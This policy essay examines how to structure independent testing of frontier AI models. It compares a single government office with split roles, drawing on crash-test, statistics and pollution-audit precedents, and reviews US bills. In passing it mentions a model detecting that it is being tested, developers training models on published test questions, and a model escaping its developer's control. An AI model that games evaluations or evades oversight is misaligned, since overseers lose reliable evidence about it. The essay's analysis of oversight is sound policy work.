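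Developers have reasons to prefer dealing with a single government body. According to Edwards, they often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. These versions would be valuable to a thief, and each additional recipient is another place they could leak from. Companies may also give more access to a tester they trust. But they can withdraw that trust, and the Associated Press reports that they can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

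Speed is the best-supported argument for a single body. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Opus 5.5 on September 22. An independent evaluation often needs 20 working days, which is longer than the gap between those launches. If three bodies each took a week in turn to agree terms, the second launch would arrive before anyone had run a test. But this argument applies only to the weeks before a release. New standards don't have to be finished in that time, and an outside record-keeper could receive a copy of the results on the day the testers finished them.

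Finally, a legislature can hold one office responsible more easily than several. After Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete, explained the position in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In Washington, White House officials reportedly ordered a halt to CAISI's reports, and Representative Khanna had to ask the Commerce Secretary about it. A single office can still be slow to answer, however. On September 7, the Commons committee complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

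### Why people trust crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the best example in favor of letting one body hold these roles. It sets American car-safety standards, runs crash tests, and gives cars star ratings for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. Its public *Vehicle Crash Test Database* contains engineering measurements from research, rating and compliance tests, so an engineer who doubts a rating can look at the data behind it.

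NHTSA also has a rival, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* includes superseded protocols dating back to 2002, so readers can see how the tests changed. In 2012 IIHS began testing crashes in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier, and many models that had done well in older tests did badly. NHTSA could not have suppressed those results, because it had no control over the cars IIHS tested, its methods or its publications.

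GAO, Congress's auditor, also examined the programme. Its *Vehicle Safety* (2005) compared it with other crash-testing programmes and concluded that it had made vehicles safer but needed changes to stay relevant. In January 2007 NHTSA published suggested improvements and called a public hearing. It announced the final changes, for cars of the 2010 model year, in *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* in July 2008. A combined body did revise its own tests in public, but it needed an outside audit first and then took about 18 months to decide. AI developers would have replaced their models several times in that time.

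| What supports trust | Crash tests | Tests of advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Public protocols | NHTSA and the IIHS both publish theirs | CAISSI explains its methods, but some benchmarks are private |
| Repeatable tests | Anyone can buy the same car | Before release, only with the developer's consent |
| Rival tester | The IIHS needs no carmaker's permission | Private evaluators exist, but developers control early access |
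| Published results | Ratings and the underlying measurements | Some reports, usually without raw results |
| Count of real harm | Official figures for road deaths and injuries | No comparable count |

AI testers can't just copy the public protocols used in crash tests. A carmaker that designs for a published crash test at least makes its car safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that trains on published test questions may only teach its model the answers. Some AI tests therefore have to stay secret, which makes a rival tester more important. But AI has no close equivalent of the IIHS, which insurers fund. Insurers want accurate tests because they pay for unsafe cars, and nobody with a similar stake seems to fund independent AI testing on that scale.

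The last row of the table may matter most. Crashes on American roads killed 42,643 people in 2003, according to GAO. If people kept dying in five-star cars, the figures would eventually show it, whatever NHTSA thought of its own tests. NHTSA's testers also don't work under pressure from a launch date because, as PolicyRisk notes, carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards.

### The UK AI Security Institute

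Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest thing in AI to a well-resourced body that combines several roles. It develops test methods, tests models and advises the government, but it does not license or fine anyone. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it and narrowed its focus to security and crime, excluding bias and freedom of speech.

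The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A minister says in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. The institute's resources may help explain why recent system cards credit it, rather than CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities.

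Money has not secured the institute's access to models. Anthropic refused to share Mythos 5.1 with it, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

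In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to assure safety properly, and called for legal powers. As of August 2026, Britain had not announced mandatory pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law requiring such tests would help against a reluctant company, but Washington could still object.

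The AI Security Institute publishes a lot about its methods. It offers a free testing toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation software and a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI. It publishes less about individual models. techUK (2024) describes the institute's original policy as keeping detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publishing selected results and declining to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok before launch, Narayan refused to say, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't list the tests and check which ones lack a published report.

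In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan gives "commercial and security sensitivities" as the reasons for this silence, but doesn't say who weighs them. A developer could probably block a report through its agreement with the institute, or by hinting that it would not share its next model. Ministers could probably block one too, because the institute is part of a government department. There seems to be no public case of either, but because the list of tests is unpublished, a blocked report might never come to light.

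The institute is also close to the people it advises. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that in September 2025 the government made a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the institute's interim director. These ties help the institute's findings reach officials who can use them. They also mean that if one of its methods failed, the person explaining the failure to the prime minister might be partly responsible for the method.

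The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, has commercial interests. It announced the institute's new name and a deal with Anthropic on economic growth in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed in October 2026 to provide up to £200 million in credits for a government biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

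Britain is a useful but incomplete example. The institute does respected work while holding several roles, but nobody needs its approval to release a model, so it has less to lose by admitting that a test was wrong. It would have more to lose if Parliament gave it the power to block releases.

### The rules for economic statistics

The United States already has rules for offices that produce figures their political superiors may dislike. In 1971 critics attacked the Nixon administration for how it described unemployment figures when they were released. Congress responded with monthly hearings, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, responded with a directive on how agencies release important statistics, according to OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. The directive now covers 36 statistics, including the monthly jobs figures, according to Brookings'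 *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

The strengthened 1985 version of OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3* settles most of the awkward decisions before anyone knows the result. In its last report of each year, an agency gives the date and time of every report due the next year. For a monthly series, it announces any change of method at least three reports ahead. Once copies of a report are ready, the agency physically secures them. The president sees the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and other people see them before release only under strict conditions. Officials outside the agency may not comment until 30 minutes after the release, a wait that was originally an hour. Every three years the agency reviews the accuracy and punctuality of each statistic, and OMB checks the review.

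An official who dislikes a jobs figure therefore cannot move it to a quieter day, change the method that month or publish a flattering interpretation beside it without visibly breaking a rule. The agencies mostly keep to their dates. OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) reports that OMB knew of only five releases, out of more than 3,700 in ten years, that unexpectedly came out 30 minutes or more late.

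CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has long followed these rules at its Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's gross domestic product. BEA's *Security and Release Procedures* (2025) limits early access to people with a clear need to know. BEA said in 2004 that policy officials outside the bureau did not review its estimates or press releases in advance. Under such rules, the Commerce Secretary would have had to wait and boast about American AI separately from CAISI's findings on DeepSeek.

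Most of the rules would transfer to AI tests with some changes.

| Rule for economic statistics | Version for AI test reports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates fixed up to a year ahead | A report due 22 working days after a tested model's launch | Developers choose the launch date |
| Three reports' notice of a new method | Publish the type of method before its first use | New attacks may not wait for a notice period |
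| Finished copies secured | A copy goes to an outside auditor | The auditor needs security clearance |
| Early access only under strict conditions | The same for ministers and White House staff | Developers need early warning to fix flaws |
| Officials wait 30 minutes to comment | No ministerial statement in the report or its release | Officials can still brief reporters privately |
| Review of each series every three years | Review every year | Few qualified reviewers |

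The 22 working days come from the directive, which sets that limit for statistics that come out at least quarterly.

The system has weak points even for economics. OMB belongs to the president's office and can grant exceptions to most of the rules. When it halved the waiting period for comments in 2024, none of the 12 public comments supported the change. On the evening of January 8, 2026, President Trump posted a chart that included jobs figures due the next morning, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026) that early disclosure can technically bring fines or jail but has usually brought only light punishment.

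### The dismissal of August 2025

In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the jobs figures, reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July and cut its combined estimate for May and June by 258,000. Hours later President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, although she had followed the rules. He claimed that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers", but CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* notes that there was no evidence for this, and that the bureau often revises its figures as more survey responses arrive.

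The rules seem to have protected the figures better. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation since, and that the bureau has reported job losses in some months. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor, Brett Matsumoto, hours after the bureau published its largest downward revisions since the ones that got McEntarfer fired. The administration might have chosen a different release date if it could have.

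The size of the Bureau of Labor Statistics helped too. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto To Head Agency*, the commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff. To falsify a jobs figure, a new commissioner would have to persuade or deceive many career statisticians. Judging by its budget, the testing centre has a few dozen people at most, so replacing its director and two or three senior staff could change much more.

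However, an administration can weaken a statistical agency without changing its figures. Before the dismissal, the administration had disbanded boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau had also cut the sample behind its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources, a problem that predates this administration. A release calendar protects a finished report, but it doesn't guarantee funding for the next one. For AI, the equivalent would be a testing office that publishes every report on time but quietly stops testing for a danger its superiors would rather not discuss.

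### Safeguards for an AI testing office

A firewall is the simplest safeguard to write down. CAISSI could bar political appointees and the staff who promote American AI abroad from seeing or editing test reports before publication, much as the BEA keeps policy officials away from its estimates. The rule could also require testers to log every contact from outside the unit. In a small office, though, the same few experts may have to do both promotion and testing, and the director usually oversees both. If White House officials co-manage the centre, as Reuters relayed in October, the pressure would come from people who are hardly bound by an internal rule. An office can also undo its own firewall, as the offshore safety bureau did in 2015.

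Fixing evaluation plans in advance makes it harder to choose tests after seeing scores. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered before patients enrolled. An AI evaluation plan would list the model version, the benchmarks, the number of attempts, the comparison models and the threshold. CAISI did something similar when it committed to its test suite before testing DeepSeek V4. An informed tester can still choose a favourable suite in advance. Some changes to a plan are also legitimate, for instance when a model detects that it is being tested, so the plan would have to allow them, with a date and a reason for each. The safeguard therefore depends on somebody outside the office reading the reasons.

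A publication deadline prevents the office from choosing when to release bad news. The deadline has to run from an event the office doesn't control, such as the model's launch, because the office can delay calling a report finished. The main weakness is that some reports will need exceptions because they contain working attacks or classified details. If the office grants the exceptions itself, it can also use them to delay embarrassing reports. It would be safer to have somebody else approve each delay and to require a short public notice that the report exists and is late. A deadline can also tire staff and make their reports less thorough.

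Sealed copies make later editing visible. The office would send its plan, raw results and first complete draft to an outside auditor, such as GAO, before any official saw them. It could also publish a hash of each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if even one character is altered. The hash of a long report reveals nothing useful about it, but an outsider could discover something as short as the NSA's cyber threshold by trying every likely number until one matched. The agency would therefore have to add a long random string to the threshold before computing the hash. Once the threshold was no longer secret, the agency could prove that it had not changed the number.

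A sealed copy shows that somebody changed a report, but not whether the change was wrong, and the first draft may already be biased. The office might also never write a draft with unwelcome findings. If every test were numbered when its plan went to the auditor, a missing draft would leave a visible gap in the sequence. This safeguard would cost little and need few AI experts, so it is one of the more practical ones for an office of CAISSI's size, but it would achieve nothing if the auditor never opened the file.

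Replication means that a second team repeats the test. The British institute is the obvious partner for CAISSI, but if the White House can keep new models from the institute until American officials have finished, the second result will arrive after the decision. Replication also takes many runs. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack suggests a true rate of about 10%. At that rate, another team making ten attempts would have a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of seeing no success, and it would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A team that reruns a flawed benchmark will reproduce the flaw, so the second team needs some freedom to choose its own method.

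An inspector general is a watchdog inside a department who can demand its records and who reports to both the department's head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate whether an official had suppressed a test result. But inspectors general usually investigate after the damage is done, few of their staff could judge a cyber benchmark, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

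Scientific-integrity rules forbid officials to alter or suppress findings for political reasons, and give staff a place to complain, but the penalties can be weak. In September 2019 NOAA, the Commerce Department's weather and ocean agency, issued an unsigned statement that backed President Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian had threatened Alabama and criticised the agency's own forecasters for contradicting it. An inquiry found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its scientific-integrity policy. In 2025 the Senate confirmed him as its head. Still, the rules produced a public finding against a senior official, which is more than outsiders can obtain about CAISI's halted reports.

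A fixed term is supposed to let a director publish bad news without fear of dismissal. But the law that gives the head of the BLS four years adds "unless sooner removed", according to the text on GovInfo, so McEntarfer had little legal protection. Congress now has less room to write a stronger clause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court still allows such limits only for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power".

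That exception gives Congress a legal reason to keep a testing office's duties narrow. A body that only tested models and published the results might have some chance of fitting it, though courts could well disagree, while one that also wrote binding rules or licensed models would have almost none.

Senate confirmation may therefore protect a testing office more than a fixed term would. President Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, E.J. Antoni, was a critic of the bureau, and the White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The second choice came from the bureau's staff. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, so the White House could remove one after four days without needing the Senate to approve a successor.

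## Dividing the roles among separate bodies

Most safeguards for a single office depend on someone outside it to read its reasons, approve its delays or open the sealed file. A more thorough remedy is to move some of the office's roles to other bodies. Researchers and legislators produced many versions of this in 2026, most of which rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private or non-profit evaluators that a public body licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

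### A separate body for each role

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan, which is based on four principles.

1. An evaluator's findings are evidence, not verdicts. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
2. Those who set the rules do not apply them. Lawmakers define which risks and uses need an evaluation, standards bodies define good practice, and neither runs tests.
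3. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves. Another body licenses the evaluators and checks their work.
4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. Developers pay into a common fund, and the fund picks the evaluator.

CAISSI breaks the second principle because it both writes guidelines and runs tests. The plan would divide its work, along with much work that nobody does yet, among about ten bodies.

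| Body | Job | What it sees of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Define which risks and uses need an evaluation | Anonymous findings from many evaluations |
| Standards-setting bodies | Write the criteria and the reporting rules | The same |
| Validation institutions | Check that test methods measure what they are meant to | The same |
| Certification bodies | Certify individual evaluators | The same |
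| IVOs | Run the evaluations | Their own work |
| Designation and oversight body | Licenses IVOs and reviews their work | The full report |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees, then chooses and pays the IVO | Nothing |
| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes over access | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| Panel of other IVOs | Reviews contested findings | The same |
| Regulators and courts | Decide the consequences | The full report |

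Suppose the law required an evaluation of a new model. Interested IVOs would each send the fund a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would first discard any plan that was technically weak or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. The developer could object to the winner because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

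If the developer refused to hand over information, the arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the information still did not arrive, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a developer could not pass by withholding data. The fund would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages, whatever it found. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

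The plan also has five tiers of publication. The developer, the designation body and any regulator or court that had to act on the report would get it in full. Arbitrators and review panels would get the parts relevant to their case. When one company builds a product on another's model, each would see the findings about its own system without the other's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized patterns across many evaluations. The public would get a short structured statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limits.

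The guaranteed public statement would probably help most with the problem of one body controlling the record. Outsiders have seen only a handful of CAISI's reports, and these statements would at least let them count the tests and see how each one ended. But a short statement would not have let them dispute the cost comparison in CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, which required knowing which American model CAISI had chosen and what prices it had used.

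The second principle also has a drawback, because the people who write the standards would see only anonymous summaries of what the testers found, which could hide a flaw that shows up in one transcript. Validation studies would catch some of these flaws, and IVOs would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question, but both would be slower than one team noticing that its own benchmark is broken.

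The plan is less divided at the top than its principles suggest. The fund administrator would have its own governors but sit inside the designation body, so the organisation that licenses evaluators would also house the one that gives them work. Kalkar and colleagues want the designation body to run no evaluations itself, and suggest it may need protection from political shifts and government salary caps. It could be private, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. They acknowledge that many of these bodies, including the designation body and the fund administrator, do not exist yet or have no mandate for these roles.

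Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which ran the unpublished NIST exercise in 2024, and all four belong to organisations in the evaluation field, so they have an interest in a market for IVOs. Some of their rules would cost IVOs money, though, such as the ban on selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

### A clearinghouse, or a regulator run by the industry

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme. One federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit, but it would not test anything itself.

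The memo's case for private auditors rests partly on two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* (2026) concerned the president's power to dismiss officials. The Federation of American Scientists expects these rulings to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies, and instead wants Congress to give agencies a role in supervising private auditors.

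The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president could presumably pressure it as easily as any other. Using private auditors would still help, because an official who disliked a finding would have to influence a range of them, whereas replacing a few people at CAISI could change everything it produces. That advantage would shrink if the clearinghouse, which would control both accreditation and assignments, used those powers to favour compliant auditors.

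The opt-in fee is a weaker point because the developers with the most to hide could stay out, unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit. A compulsory fee would need an act of Congress, which is why Kalkar and colleagues ask Congress to pass one.

According to news reports in July 2026, the White House was considering a regulator that the AI industry would run. American finance has a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is private and funded by stockbrokers. It inspects stockbrokers, writes rules for them and punishes those who break the rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Such a body can pay market salaries and hire from the companies it oversees, which would ease the shortage of testers.

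But an industry-run regulator would put most of the five roles back in one body. The conflict of interest would change from a government's stake in its own standards to an industry's stake in lenient ones. The regulator's files would also be harder to obtain, since the Freedom of Information Act does not normally cover private bodies. Much would depend on who supervised it. If the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, did so, neither the regulator nor the department would have much reason to announce that a standard was too easy.

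The American accounting profession largely policed itself until the collapse of the energy company Enron, after which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Companies must pay a fee to support the board, and Kalkar and colleagues take it as a model for their fund. The resemblance is only partial, because the accounting fee pays for the body that inspects the auditors, while companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. The accounting example therefore doesn't show what happens when companies lose that choice.

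### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor and sent the report to the state's pollution regulator.

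The researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, a step known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured their pollution independently as well.

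Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they passed nearly nine in ten of the plants that exceeded the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants they were assigned by lottery, so the improvement did not come only from excluding dishonest firms. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

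The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the fee or the back-checks. But it is strong evidence that auditors will tell clients what they want to hear when those clients choose and pay them. Developers choose and pay most private AI evaluators today. Random assignment and central pay would most likely fix the developer's side of the conflict.

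The evidence from Gujarat is much less informative about a government that is itself the interested party. Gujarat's regulator wanted to know which plants were over the pollution limit, and it let outside researchers measure its auditors' errors. A government that had approved a model or written the benchmark might prefer not to learn of its flaws. Even if it paid auditors centrally, it could drop the ones whose findings embarrassed it. Assigning auditors by lottery would make that harder, because nobody could steer work to a friendly auditor, but someone would still decide who was eligible.

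The limit in Gujarat was also a fixed number, measured by a well-established method, and nobody in the experiment had to ask whether the limit was right. In AI testing, where to set the limit is often the main question, and back-checks cannot settle it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest forms of AI effectively. Central pay would make evaluators more willing to report what they found, but it would not help them decide what to measure.

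A study of the government's own conflict would need a different design. A testing office could, for example, randomly assign its benchmarks for review by either an outside team or its own staff, then compare how many faults each group reported. No testing office seems to have tried this.

### State laws and federal bills

The table below shows who would hold each role under the main American laws and bills. The last column shows whether one office in the Commerce Department would write the standards, license the evaluators, hold the results and block models. The state entries are based on the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues.

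| Measure | Writes the rules | Approves and hires evaluators | Holds the results | Can block a model | One Commerce office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws, September 2026) | The state sets criteria for IVOs | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors; no developer has to hire one | No compulsory report | No power listed | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, July 2026) | The legislature | No licensing body; auditors must be competent and financially independent | The developer and its auditor, at first | No power listed | No |
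| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | CAISI, through voluntary standards | CAISI licenses IVOs and also tests models | CAISI, for its own tests | No power listed | Nearly, apart from blocking |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A new Under Secretary; CAISI develops evaluation standards | The Under Secretary licenses IVOs; developers hire them | The Under Secretary, the developer, the IVO and willing states | The Commerce Secretary | Largely, though the blocking power sits one level up |
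| FRONTIER Act (revised, November 2026) | A Commerce regulator, without binding safety standards | IVOs do the testing | Unclear | The government | Probably much as in July |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | A Commerce regulator | IVOs do the testing | Unclear | The regulator, since release needs approval | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | The government, with CAISI able to set limits | No IVOs; government evaluators work inside companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary | Yes, and the government would do the testing too |

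The state laws divide the roles mostly by leaving some of them unfilled. In California, IVOs must be designated by 2028 and AI auditors must register by 2029, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. Illinois requires audits from 2028, but no body decides who is qualified to carry them out.

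The Great American AI Act draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have given the most roles to CAISI itself. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the centre would have written voluntary standards, evaluated models and run the licensing of evaluators, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have licensed its own competitors, which the international standard for accreditors forbids.

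In July the two introduced the next version, the FRONTIER Act, which moved the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its heaviest duties to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess its safety practices at least every six months. The Under Secretary would also write the minimum requirements for those assessments, revoke IVOs' licences and order extra assessments, including to check an earlier finding.

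The proposal handles the record better than CAISSI does now. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy with the secrets removed, and explain what it had removed and why. State attorneys general could also request the reports. The developer and the IVO would each keep a full copy for five years. Because the developer would publish the reports, an administration that disliked one could not simply order a government office to stop publishing, as officials reportedly did in June.

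This division of roles has a gap in disputes over what the developer removes. A state attorney general who thought a developer had removed too much could ask for a review, but the Under Secretary would conduct it.

The IVOs would also depend on the Under Secretary in ways that could discourage them from reporting problems. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding every element of its testing plan adequate. If an IVO approved a developer's safeguards and they later proved inadequate, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception does not seem to cover an IVO that discovers its own mistake, yet the bill requires IVOs to report within seven days when an earlier finding no longer holds. An IVO that complied could therefore lose its licence and its business.

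If the fault lay in the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, the Under Secretary would be judging whether to blame the requirements or the IVO.

The Commerce Secretary would decide whether to issue a blocking order. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe, roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that lasts 45 days and a final one that lasts 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, none of which was available to Anthropic in June.

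But the Under Secretary who writes the rules would answer to the Secretary who issues the orders, and the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The bill's definitions include the new officer, but the summary lists no section that creates an office for the job. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes this omission.

Trahan's revision of November 19 keeps the structure but treats state laws differently. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under the revision. The full text was still unpublished on November 29.

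That change matters for the conflict of interest as well as for federalism. A state with its own audit standard is a second rule-setter that the Commerce Department does not control. The July text would have ruled out a second rule-setter. If California's evaluators failed a model that federal evaluators had passed, somebody would have to explain the difference, much as the insurers' crash tests revealed weaknesses in cars that had done well in older tests.

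*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the two bills that followed it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval, based on tests by IVOs, before an advanced model is released. Any bias would then matter more, because an approval is a public commitment that the approving office would later have to defend.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer first released an outline, and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said the aim was to bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve, and the Commerce Secretary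 could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and for controlling developers they are probably right. It also concentrates power the most, because one department would set the standard, test against it and act on the result. Developers' choice of evaluator would no longer matter, but the government's own conflict of interest would be as large as it could be. The bill therefore has a greater need than the other two for someone outside the department to read the record.

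Under a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would test the models within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release anyway if the government missed its deadline. The rule-writer and the tester would therefore be in different departments, though the NSA would come close to deciding on releases as well as testing models.

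Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The Commerce Department would register outside evaluators, but it could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill separates deciding from testing more cleanly than any of the other proposals. It comes from a company that had two models switched off in June, and it sets a very high threshold for a halt: a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

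None of the federal bills had become law by early December. They lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The White House Accord and California's experts

The current arrangement is voluntary while Congress drafts bills. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR.

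In the first week of December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up that autumn, gave developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards for the controls that those auditors may have to check.

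Under the accord, developers pick their own auditors and pay them unless somebody sets up a fund to do so. This is close to the system in Gujarat before the experiment, except that no regulator receives the reports. Public scrutiny may help a little. A few famous companies hiring auditors in public will attract more attention than hundreds of factories did, and an auditor caught reporting too favourably on one of them would lose its reputation as well as the client.

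There are already signs of strain over what staff may tell evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, staff who have seen colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less, and neither a lottery nor a central fund would change that.

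California is considering a question that the accord does not address. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed experts to advise on whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that their recommendations were due in November.

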